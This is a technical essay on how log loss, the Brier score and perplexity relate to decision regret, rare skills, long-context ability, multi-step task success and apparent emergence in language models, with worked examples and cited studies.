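Feng and colleagues also define an "informativeness gap", the largest advantage one forecaster offers over another in any decision, with payoffs scaled so that no action's payoff differs by more than 1 between rain and no rain. It equals twice the largest vertical distance by which one forecaster's Murphy curve lies below the other's. Erin's gap over Frank is 0.40, and Frank's over Erin is 0.09. A company choosing one model for many unknown customers would learn more from these two gaps than from a single difference in log loss.

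### The square-root guarantee

Dominance compares two models, but a single model's excess loss also limits how much anyone can lose by acting on its probabilities.

Suppose a user's payoff always lies between 0 and 1. Outcome i has true probability pᵢ, and the model gives it qᵢ. Let b be the action that is really best and a the action that looks best according to the model. The user's regret is

regret = Σ pᵢ × (payoff of b − payoff of a)

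where the payoffs are those for outcome i. If we replace pᵢ with qᵢ, the sum can't be positive, because a looks at least as good as b under the model's probabilities. Subtracting that second sum therefore can't make the total smaller:

regret ≤ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × (payoff of b − payoff of a)

The two payoffs differ by at most 1, so the right-hand side is at most Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that this sum is never more than the square root of twice the KL divergence, which is the excess loss. Hence

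regret ≤ √(2 × excess loss)

Hutter gives this proof in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*. The inequality holds for any finite number of outcomes and any set of actions. It also holds over many predictions, with average regret on the left and average excess loss on the right.

| Excess loss (nats) | Regret is at most |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 0.001 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 |
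| 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1 |

The guarantee is strong when excess loss is close to zero. At 0.1 nats, it still allows a user to lose almost half the range between the best and worst payoffs. At 0.5 nats or more, it rules nothing out, because regret can't exceed the full range.

The bound can't be tightened much at an excess loss of 0.1 nats, because the regret can come close to it. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.72 and a model puts it just below 0.5, which gives an excess loss of about 0.1 nats. A user who is paid 1 for guessing correctly and 0 otherwise will guess that the event won't happen, and will be right 28% of the time instead of 72%. The regret is 0.44, and the bound is 0.45.

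The estimate cited earlier put DeepSeek's base model 0.017 nats per byte above the floor. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 0.07 nats per token, which gives a bound of 0.37. If the fitted floor is too high, the true bound is even weaker. So even a model that appears to have removed nearly all of its avoidable loss has only a loose guarantee for decisions about single tokens.

Hutter has a better bound for easy problems, where someone who knew the true probabilities would rarely go wrong. If L is that person's expected loss, on the same scale from 0 to 1, then

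regret ≤ 2 × excess loss + 2 × √(L × excess loss)

When L is zero, an excess loss of 0.01 nats limits regret to 0.02, compared with 0.14 under the general bound. This would apply to a task such as copying a figure from a table, where the context determines the one right answer.

Other scores generally wouldn't give a faster rate. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (Bao and Takatsu, 2024) shows that, for a broad class of strictly proper scores, the guaranteed bound on the error in the probabilities can't shrink faster than the square root of the excess loss. Halving that bound therefore takes about a fourfold cut in excess loss.

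The bound also limits only the most that a user can lose. When excess loss falls from 0.10 to 0.05 nats, that maximum falls from 0.45 to 0.32, but a user who was losing 0.02 may now be losing 0.10, since both figures are well within the limit.

### When there are many possible outcomes

Suppose a model reads a medical record and predicts the next token after "The patient takes a daily dose of", where the correct token is "5", for 5 milligrams. Two versions of the model both give "5" a probability of 0.6. The first spreads the remaining 0.4 over harmless alternatives, such as "five" and "about", while the second puts all of it on "50", a tenfold overdose. Both versions receive a log penalty of −ln 0.6, or 0.51.

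The log score is local, meaning it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. According to *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (Painsky and Wornell, 2018), it is the only proper score with this property. With only two outcomes, locality doesn't set the log score apart, because one probability determines the other. Locality is convenient in pretraining because the text shows which token came next, and only that token's probability has to be scored.

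Averaging over many records doesn't always solve the problem. If the harmless alternatives occur in records like this one, a model that moves their probability to "50" will get large penalties whenever they appear. But if such records always contain "5", the model has the same expected excess loss whether it puts that probability on the harmless alternatives or on "50", which is dangerous.

The Brier score is not local. For many outcomes, it adds up the squared errors on all of them, so the penalty is 0.32 if the 0.4 is all on "50" and 0.20 if it is spread evenly over four harmless tokens. The second penalty is lower because the error is less concentrated, not because the tokens are harmless. If all of the 0.4 were on "five", the penalty would also be 0.32. Neither formula depends on what the tokens mean.

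To include the harm, one has to start from the decision. Suppose a hospital's software can fill in the dose or ask a pharmacist to check it. A check costs $20, filling in "50" would cause $1,000 of harm on average, and filling in "10" would cause $100. If the software fills in a dose by drawing from the model's probabilities, a check is worthwhile when

1,000 × q("50") + 100 × q("10") > 20

The threshold for "50" is 0.02 if "10" is impossible, but drops to 0.01 if "10" has a probability of 0.1, so a single threshold on one probability no longer describes the decision. With three outcomes, the boundary between two actions is a line, and with more outcomes it is a surface, so a diagram with one threshold axis can't show every possible user.

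There is still a suitable score for any particular decision. In *Properization*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) describe a general method that finds the best action according to the forecast, then scores the forecast by the loss from that action given the actual outcome. The result is always a proper score. A hospital could score a model this way if it knew the possible actions and the loss from each under each outcome. Someone who pretrains a general model doesn't know these, so the square-root bound is useful because it holds without them. If the excess log loss is small enough, even the user whose possible actions could do the most harm would lose little by relying on the model's forecasts.

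### The dispute over tiny probabilities

Selten objected to how the log score handles small differences between small probabilities, and also to its infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens. In the passage that Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, he wrote that the penalty treats this mistake as "an unforgivable sin".

The log score also favours cautious forecasts, because it puts heavy weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. Suppose the true probability is 0.2 and two forecasters say 0.1 and 0.3. Their expected Brier scores are equal, but the log regret is 0.044 for the first and 0.026 for the second. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves more generally that the log score ranks the less informative of two comparable forecasts higher. Whether this is a fault depends on the users' thresholds, because the first forecaster misleads users with thresholds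 between 0.1 and 0.2, and the second misleads those with thresholds between 0.2 and 0.3.

Medical statisticians had complained that the Brier score averages over thresholds that no doctor would use. In response, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proposes versions of the Brier and log scores that count only a chosen band of thresholds. To calculate one, an evaluator moves every forecast outside the band to the nearest edge, computes the usual score, and subtracts the score a perfect forecaster would get after the same adjustment.

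Flores and colleagues tested this by comparing four models that predict breast cancer risk. Some women at higher risk can take tamoxifen as prevention, but experts disagree about how high the risk should be before they do, and commonly recommended thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. The team had trained one of the four models with a focus on a threshold of 2%.

| | Best of the other models | Model focused on 2% |
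|---|---|---|
| Log loss, all thresholds | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Log loss, 1.66% to 3% only | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The focused model had the worst overall log loss of the four but the best results in the range that matters for this treatment, so someone choosing by ordinary log loss would have rejected it. Moderate changes to the edges of that range did not change the ranking. This is a stronger objection to log loss than Selten's because it identifies patients who would get worse decisions and does not depend on absurdly small probabilities.

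But a bounded score depends on choosing the right band. It is proper but not strictly proper, so if the band ends at 3%, forecasts of 5% and 90% get the same score. If guidelines later raised the threshold to 10%, the evaluation would not show which model to use. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes a related proposal for when a disease may be more or less common in the clinic than in the test data. The proposal is to average an adjusted log score over a plausible range of disease rates, on the view that a model may need to be calibrated only within the corresponding band.

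Defenders of log loss can start from the same uncertainty about users. Painsky and Wornell prove that a small excess log loss guarantees a small excess under every smooth, strictly proper score that is convex, meaning that its penalties never grow more slowly as a forecast gets further from the outcome. The weight functions give a short proof. For a convex score, t w(t) can't decrease as t rises and (1 − t) w(t) can't increase. Using the first fact below one half and the second above it gives, at every threshold,

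w(t) ≤ ½ w(½) × 1/(t(1 − t))

Because the last factor is the log weight, the regret under any such score is at most ½ w(½) times the excess log loss. For the Brier score, this constant is 1.

Low regret under another score does not guarantee low log regret. If an event has a probability of 0.001 and a forecaster gives it zero, the Brier regret is one millionth and the log regret is infinite. A developer who minimised the Brier score could therefore miss errors that matter a great deal to an insurer. Painsky and Wornell acknowledge that the drawback of log loss's universality is slower convergence, since log regret reaches zero no faster than regret under the other scores.

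Log loss also adds up across tokens. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the sum of their log losses is the log loss of the whole passage. Excess log loss adds up in the same way, and the total is the number of extra nats needed to store the text in a compressed file. The sum of the Brier scores for individual tokens has no such meaning.

The total has a practical meaning for a gambler who bets all her money in every round and divides it among the outcomes in proportion to a model's probabilities. On average, the logarithm of her wealth grows by less each round than that of a gambler who uses the true probabilities at the same odds, and the difference is the model's excess loss. After 100 rounds, she typically has 37% as much money as the other gambler if the excess is 0.01 nats, and about 1/22,000 as much if it is 0.1 nats. If she bets nothing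 on an outcome that then happens, she loses everything, so "unforgivable sin" is a fair description in her case.

Few people stake everything they have on each decision, so this doesn't show that log loss suits most users. Log loss is easiest to justify as a training objective, when nobody knows what people will do with the model. Once someone has a particular use in mind, as regulators and customers usually do, the case for a bounded score or a direct test of the decision is much stronger.

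### What carries over to language models

All of these guarantees apply to decisions based on the probabilities being scored. Some uses of language models involve such decisions. For example, a company might ask a model whether an answer is faulty, read the probability of "Yes" as the next token, and send the answer to a reviewer if that probability is above 0.2. The square-root bound then applies, but the excess loss in the formula has to be the excess loss on that question, not the average over general text.

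Most people use a language model to write an essay or a program and never see a probability. Hutter's theorem assumes that actions don't influence what comes next. That assumption fails when a model generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of the context for later tokens.

One can get around this by treating the whole text as a single outcome, but then the excess that matters is the total over all its tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, the total reaches 0.5 after 50 tokens, and beyond that the bound guarantees nothing. At the rough estimate of 0.07 for DeepSeek's model, this happens after about seven tokens. Models with an excess this large clearly write useful programs, so their usefulness must come from something the theorem doesn't cover. For instance, many different programs solve the same problem, and a model can do well without matching the probability of each one.

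Low excess loss does guarantee close imitation. Suppose a model's total excess loss over a passage is D, and it writes by drawing tokens from its own probabilities. Then the frequency of any feature, such as a grammatical error, a correct proof or a wrong dose, differs between its passages and the original text by at most √(D/2). If D is 0.02, that is ten percentage points. A model with no excess loss would answer medical questions correctly exactly as often as the people whose text it had learned to predict, and would repeat their mistakes at the same rate.

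## What an average over text leaves out

Real models have excess loss, and the harm it does depends on which tokens it affects. Because pretraining loss is an average, a model that is slightly wrong about millions of commas can have the same loss as one that is badly wrong about a few drug doses.

### A skill that decides one token in 100,000

Suppose that one token in every 100,000 depends on knowing which drugs are dangerous together, and that a new model raises the probability of the right token from 0.2 to 0.9. On those tokens the loss falls by ln(0.9/0.2), or 1.50 nats. Averaged over all the text, the fall is

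1.50 ÷ 100,000 = 0.000015 nats

If the old model's loss was 2, the new model's is 1.999985, a difference too small to see on a loss curve. But a pharmacist who asks about drug interactions would find that the new model usually answers correctly the questions that the old one usually got wrong.

Suppose that one token in ten is a comma, a line break or the end of a stock phrase, and that a different new model raises the probability of these tokens from 0.90 to 0.95. Its loss falls by 0.0054 nats, about 360 times as much. Its users would hardly notice, because the old model already ranked the right token first. If the new model had also lost its knowledge of drug interactions, so that the probability of the right token there dropped from 0.9 to 0.2, the loss would still have fallen by 0.0054 nats.

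A bigger test set would help, but it would have to be very large. Two models' penalties differ a little on almost every token, and these differences make the effect of the drug skill hard to detect. If the differences are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, the test set needs 1.6 billion tokens for a fall of 0.000015 nats in the average penalty to reach even twice its standard error.

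The log score gives some decision thresholds more weight than others, and averaging it over the test text also weights each kind of token by its frequency. Neither set of weights depends on how much harm a mistake does. Scoring only the drug tokens would make the improvement obvious, since it is 1.50 nats there and a few hundred tokens would be enough to show it, but someone would first have to find those tokens.

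### Finding the tokens that matter

Researchers noticed that models with low perplexity on long texts often did badly on tasks that required reading them. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* suggested that perplexity may only reflect how well a model uses nearby text, rather than information from much earlier in a long document.

*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) begins with LongEval, a test in which a model reads a long list of labelled lines, each containing a number, and must then give the number from one of them. The expected answer mostly repeats the wording of the question, and only the number depends on the list. With two models and prompts of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, perplexity on the number closely tracked accuracy, but perplexity on the rest of the answer was almost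 unrelated to it.

Ordinary text doesn't come with its important tokens marked, so Fang and colleagues used a strong model to pick them out. This model predicts each token twice, once from the whole document so far and once from only the last 4,096 tokens. A token is a key token if

ln(probability from the whole document) − ln(probability from the short extract) > 2

ln(probability from the whole document) > −2

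The upper condition means that the distant text makes the token at least 7.4 times as likely. The lower one excludes tokens whose probability is below 0.135 even with the whole document, because these are too hard to predict. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens depended this strongly on distant text.

Fang and colleagues then measured nine models' perplexity on 50 of these reports and compared it with the models' scores on three tests of long-document ability. A correlation of −1 in the table would mean that lower perplexity corresponded perfectly to higher scores.

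| Correlation with score on | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on all tokens | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Perplexity on key tokens | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

Ordinary perplexity was useless for choosing among these models, but perplexity on a small share of the tokens worked very well. Nine models is a small sample, but the result held when a much smaller model chose the key tokens. It did not hold when each model chose its own. Some evidence also goes beyond correlation. When the team fine-tuned a model with extra weight on tokens that benefit from distant text, its LongEval accuracy after 200 steps was 46%, compared with 24% with the usual loss. The gain was smaller in other settings, and in a few there was none.

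Different skills have different key tokens. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tried the long-document measure on short chains of reasoning and found a rank correlation of about 0.6, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The measure also needs enough key tokens to average over. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) excluded documents with fewer than ten because their scores were sometimes extremely high.

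The plain average can be informative, even on long documents. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that when researchers extended a single base model to longer texts in several ways, the versions with lower perplexity did better on long-document tasks. The versions were otherwise nearly identical, so there was presumably less unrelated variation to obscure the skill. One useful skill can also account for most of a difference in the average. *Zoology* (2023) compared attention, the mechanism Transformers use to relate tokens to each other, with an alternative that needs less compute. On average, 82% of the perplexity gap came from tokens that a model could predict by recalling an association from earlier in the text, though finding this required a token-by-token breakdown.

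*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the amount of context improved the predictions of more than 40% of tokens in almost every setting, so the benefit was not confined to a small minority. This finding and that of Fang and colleagues can both be true if many tokens gain a little from distant text and a few gain a lot.

### Mistakes with almost no effect on the loss

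Averaging can also hide a mistake within a single answer. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* for a task in which a model must copy a string of 0s and 1s.

Suppose a model can correctly copy the first N bits of some infinite string, however large N is. If one bit in a long enough opening stretch is flipped, the model will write out the original string instead of the altered one, because changing one token among very many barely changes a Transformer's output. The model gets only that bit wrong. If the loss on that bit is 10 nats and the string has 100,000 bits, the mistake adds 0.0001 nats to the average. As the strings get longer, the average loss on the altered string approaches the average loss on the original. If the model is almost certain about the original, both averages are close to zero.

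The proof assumes that the model always outputs its most likely token, that no penalty is infinite, and that the model encodes token positions in a way that meets a technical condition, as most current methods do. Its strongest assumption is that the model copies correctly at every length, always giving the right bit a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin. Real models probably don't do this. The theorem also shows only that a misleading string exists, not how long it must be or how often people would encounter one.

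If the model samples its output from its probabilities, whether the output is correct depends on chance. A model that gives each correct bit a probability of 0.9999 will make an error in 1,000 bits at most 10% of the time. It will usually copy the original string correctly, but if 1,000 bits is long enough for the flipped bit to have little effect on the model's probabilities, it will usually copy the altered string incorrectly.

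Veličković and colleagues looked for the effect in Google's Gemma 3 4B by asking it to copy strings of zeros, some of which ended in a 1. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two kinds of string moved closer together. The results were noisy, partly because Gemma sometimes ended its answer too early, but a small Transformer trained only to copy showed the same pattern.

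The same paper describes a problem that would remain even if there were only one token to score. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, is right with frequency a, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. Then

loss = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

Many combinations of accuracy and confidence give the same loss, and plotting them produces a curve of equal perplexity. A more confident model has a lower loss only if its accuracy is above the curve.

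| Model | Accuracy | Probability given to its answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90% | 0.60 | 0.551 |
| D | 80% | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| E | 70% | 0.70 | 0.611 |
| F | 80% | 0.95 | 0.640 |

Model D makes twice as many mistakes as C but has a lower loss because it is more confident. Model F is right more often than E but has a higher loss because it is very confident when it is wrong. With a confidence of 0.95, F would need an accuracy of 81% to match E's loss.

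Veličković and colleagues consider perplexity inherently skewed for this reason. That seems too harsh, because a proper score is supposed to penalise wrong probabilities. When model C reports 0.60 for answers that are right 90% of the time, it misleads anyone whose decision threshold lies between those values. But people who only read the answers should choose C. If its developer adjusted the reported probability to 0.90, the loss would fall from 0.551 to 0.325 without changing any answers, so a large fall in loss can be of no use to these users.

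The team trained a small Transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, saving a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, the correlation between the copies' loss and accuracy was −0.94, so loss was a very good guide to accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst losses. This is one small model on a task known to be hard for Transformers, but it clearly shows that loss can track ability on familiar text without tracking it on unfamiliar text.

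### The text used for testing and the text used for training

The choice of test text can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed models trained on two collections of text. C4 is a cleaned-up crawl of the web, and RedPajama also contains code, books and papers. A collection looks better if its models do better on a task than other models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on C4 text and worse when it was measured on code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, the two collections looked the same when loss was measured on C4 text, but C4 looked much better when it was measured on code.

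The likely reason is that C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it predicts code badly, however well it predicts English. If such a model has the same loss on code as a RedPajama model, it is probably stronger in other ways.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of training text directly. The three models below had the same size and design, and each had been trained on about 8 billion tokens from a different collection. (FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for their educational value.) The last column is the average loss on the correct answers to five sets of test questions.

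| Training text | Loss on C4 | Loss on the Pile | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Average over five texts | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.17 | 4.13 | 3.31 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | 3.70 | 2.75 | 3.32 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.66 | 4.02 | 2.90 | 3.63 | 3.88 |

Each model is the best of the three on its own kind of text, so a developer could make any of them look best by choosing the test text. Averaging the loss over five texts doesn't solve this problem. The model trained on the Pile has the lowest average loss, but the FineWeb-Edu model, which has the highest, is far better at predicting correct answers. Its advantage comes from school science and exam questions. The C4 model does best on two tests of everyday common sense.

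Average loss is a better guide to loss on correct answers when models are trained on the same text. The Pile model in the table uses the Mamba architecture, which is very different from a Transformer. A Llama model, which is a Transformer, had the same average loss when trained on the Pile, and its loss on correct answers was 4.68, against 4.70 for the Mamba model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found this pattern across more than 6,000 saved copies of models. For a given training text, loss on general text predicted loss on the test questions. Model size, context length and training settings had almost no effect on this relationship, and architecture and tokenizer had little, but changing the training text shifted the whole curve relating the two losses. The match isn't exact. With FineWeb-Edu, the Llama model had a slightly lower average loss than the Mamba model but a higher loss on correct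 answers, 4.04 against 3.88.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, describe a perplexity–capability correspondence, in which models pretrained on the same data have equal capabilities if they have equal loss. They checked it on two versions of the Transformer that place normalisation, a stabilising step, at different points. On several easy tests, accuracy followed the same trend against loss for both versions. The correspondence implies that two such models should gain a capability at about the same loss, but it doesn't let anyone predict capabilities in advance, since some appear abruptly.

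A developer choosing between two designs can therefore train both on the same data and pick the one with the lower loss. But according to the same paper, changing the data breaks the correspondence, and developers change their data from one generation of models to the next. Using a fixed test text, such as OpenAI's internal code, does not solve this, because the models being compared still learned from different text. Without further evidence, equal losses don't show that two companies' models are equally capable, or that this year's model has caught up with last year's. Even on fixed data, it is uncertain how closely the correspondence holds for the largest models, because most of the evidence comes from small ones.

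### Whether the last gains matter most

Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) starts from similar arithmetic but draws the opposite conclusion. A model first learns how common each letter is, which lowers its loss from 8 bits per character to about 5. Learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, and at about 2 bits the model's sentences begin to make sense. After that, the gains are tiny. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering ten sentences later that someone in a story has died lowers it by less than 0.0001 bits.

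According to Branwen, these gains are tiny because the model has already learned the easy patterns. To keep improving, it has to learn what is left, including cause and effect, people's motives and the direction of an argument. People can predict text at roughly 0.7 bits per character, and the essay argues that the gap between them and the models of 2020 was everything those models failed to understand. Branwen writes that "the last bits are deepest", and they may also be worth the most. Almost everyone performs everyday actions well. People differ mainly in rare choices, and one bad decision among millions can put someone in prison. A small improvement in the average can be very valuable if it comes from decisions like that.

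Later research supports the idea that models learn common patterns first. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats a model's knowledge as many separate skills, learned in order of how often text requires them. If the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), the reducible loss left after n skills is roughly proportional to n^−α, the familiar power law. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) followed individual tokens through more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped over a short period and then levelled off. The drop came early for many tokens and later for progressively fewer, and this timing accounted for the shape of the overall loss curve.

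GPT-3 was Branwen's main example of what a lower loss can bring. It could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 could hardly do. The essay puts GPT-3's loss at about half of GPT-2's, but it appears to compare bits with nats. In nats, the loss fell by about a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.73. If anything, this correction strengthens the argument, since a smaller fall in loss came with the same gain in ability, although OpenAI had also changed the training data. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* goes further, suggesting that the number of tasks a model can solve may rise faster and faster as its loss approaches the floor.

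The dilution arithmetic supports part of this. If late progress consists of skills as rare as the one about drugs, a fall of 0.01 nats represents more than 600 of them. A late fall could then matter far more than an early one of the same size. Some evidence also suggests that gains can come from tokens that require thought. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) traced one improvement in loss mainly to tokens of moderate to high difficulty, many of which depend on combining information from the context. The hardest tokens contributed less because they were mostly noise that no model could predict.

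But the argument that reasoning *must* improve holds only very close to the floor. The average excess loss on any group of tokens can't be negative, so the excess on the drug tokens is at most the total excess divided by their share of the text. To guarantee an excess below 0.1 nats on those tokens, the total would have to be below 0.000001 nats per token. The rough estimate for DeepSeek's base model was 0.07, 70,000 times too high. At that level, a model could lower its loss for a long time without learning anything about drug interactions. Branwen listed this risk among the reasons for doubt, noting that a model might go on absorbing surface patterns and facts without ever learning to reason.

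Rare patterns are not necessarily deep ones. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay based largely on practical experience of training models, points out that a model trained on web text learns forum styles and celebrity gossip before any serious mathematics, because they are more common. Difficult mathematical text often has a lower perplexity than random web pages, since it is fairly predictable to a reader who follows the reasoning, while a blogger may mention a friend's name or change the subject unexpectedly. The essay still predicts that mathematical ability will improve as loss on web text falls, but that the benefit will become very small at large scale.

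Developers can get a model to learn a rare skill much earlier by adding training data that uses it. If they add enough worked mathematics, for example, a skill needed to predict one token in 100,000 may be needed for one in 1,000. The model's loss on ordinary web text may barely change, or even rise if the mathematics replaces web pages.

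## From token probabilities to success on whole tasks

A developer may measure loss on exactly the tokens that matter, but users want finished work, such as a working program or a correct sum, which usually depends on many tokens at once. A tiny change in the loss on each token can therefore move the model from usually failing to usually succeeding.

### A hundred steps in a row

Suppose a 100-step task fails if the model makes a single mistake. If the model has the same probability of getting each step right, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, its chance of completing the task is that probability raised to the power of 100.

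| Probability of getting a step right | Loss per step (nats) | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1054 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 99% |

When the probability of getting each step right rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the loss per step falls by 0.095 nats and the success rate on the whole task rises from almost zero to 37%. When the probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the loss falls by only 0.009 nats, but the success rate rises to 90%. On a loss curve, progress would seem to slow to about a tenth of its earlier pace just as the model became good enough to use.

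Since the loss per step is −ln(probability), the table follows from one formula:

success = e^(−number of steps × loss per step)

By this formula, the model succeeds half the time on tasks whose length in steps is ln 2 divided by the loss per step. That length is 69 steps when the probability of success per step is 0.99, and 693 when it is 0.999. Halving the loss per step doubles the length, which may partly explain why the tasks that METR tracks can get longer quickly while pretraining loss falls slowly.

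The same formula makes success hard to forecast. If a forecast of the loss per step is off by 0.01 nats, the forecast of success is off by a factor of 2.7 on a 100-step task and about 150 on a 500-step task.

The loss in this formula has to be measured on steps with one right answer. The average loss on ordinary text would give nonsense, because much of that loss comes from words that no one could predict and no task depends on. At 2 nats per token, the formula would put a model's chance of getting ten tokens right at about 1 in 500 million.

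### Clustered mistakes and repairs

Real mistakes tend to cluster in the same tasks. Suppose a model misunderstands the instructions in one task out of ten, where it has a 10% chance of getting each step wrong, and makes no mistakes in the other nine. It still gets 99% of all steps right, and its average loss per step is 0.0105 nats, almost the same as before. But it now completes 90% of tasks instead of 37%, because nearly all its mistakes come in tasks it has already failed.

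If a task has one right sequence of steps, the model's chance of producing it is e^(−total loss on the sequence), whether or not the mistakes are independent. Because the curve e^(−x) bends upwards, the average success over many tasks is at least e^(−average total loss). The simple formula therefore gives the lowest average success compatible with a given average loss, and clustering of mistakes can only raise success above that level.

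Clustering also changes how much success improves when the model makes fewer mistakes. If further training cuts the error rate in misunderstood tasks from 10% per step to 1%, the model makes a tenth as many mistakes overall, but success rises only from 90% to 94%. When mistakes were independent, a tenfold cut raised success from 37% to 90%. The developer would raise success more by preventing misunderstandings than by reducing the errors within misunderstood tasks.

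Agents can also notice and repair mistakes. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.99 but repairs half of its mistakes leaves an error in only 0.5% of steps, and completes 61% of 100-step tasks. If it repairs nine mistakes out of ten, it completes 90%, as many as a model that makes a tenth of the mistakes and repairs none. How much it can repair depends partly on the task. An agent can revise code and rerun the tests after a failure, but it often can't reverse a payment to the wrong account.

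Pretraining loss is a poor guide to how well a model notices its own mistakes, because researchers measure the loss without making the model continue from them. Two models could have the same loss on correct steps and differ greatly in how often they notice a wrong one.

### How the metric shapes the curve

The same improvement can look gradual or sudden depending on how a test is scored. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits, and a model's chance of getting each digit right is independent of the others.

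| Chance of getting a digit right | Loss per digit (nats) | Digits right on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 90% |

Partial credit, which counts correct digits, rises steadily. Exact match, which counts only perfect answers, stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect because it can miss slight ability. With 100 sums, a model that gets half of its digits right will score zero on exact match about nine times out of ten.

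This arithmetic was central to a dispute about emergence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks among the examples. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the jumps in ability were a mirage, which Schaeffer told Stanford HAI "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine describes the paper's evidence from addition problems, where models got gradually more of the digits right as they grew larger.

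A smooth improvement can look like a jump, but someone who needs the answer to a sum may have no use for partial credit. If the answer is 8,416 and a model writes 3,416, three of the four digits are right but the answer is off by 5,000. A smooth metric helps a forecaster only if it can be converted back into the score people care about, and sometimes it can't. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a word-unscrambling test on which exact match rises suddenly. Token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be changed to correct an answer, improved steadily at first and then levelled off. It hardly distinguished easy words from hard ones, and it correlated only weakly with exact match.

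Some jumps also remain under smoother metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, notes that scores can fall into two groups when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points. The average across runs may rise gradually with scale even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. A developer who trains one very large model gets only one result, which could fall in either group.

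### When performance is plotted against loss

The strongest evidence for real thresholds comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks. They plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On each task, models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did as well as a larger one with the same loss.

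Scores improved steadily from the start on eight of the tasks, including reading comprehension and TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996. On the other four tasks, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, an exam covering the 57 subjects mentioned earlier; C-Eval, a Chinese counterpart; and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

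Exact-match scoring could explain the bend on the word problems, since a model has to get several steps right before it scores anything. It can't explain the bend on the exams, which only require choosing one of four options. Du and colleagues also measured the probability that models gave to the correct option, and the bend at a loss of 2.2 was still there. The Brier score did improve before that point, because the models became less confident in their guesses without knowing more of the answers. It only moved towards 0.75, the score for giving every option a probability of 25%.

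Du and colleagues suspect that the exams were harder because they demand a wide range of knowledge. The exam format is another possible explanation, since a model has to learn to answer with a letter, but scores on RACE, a reading test with similar multiple-choice questions, improved steadily from the start.

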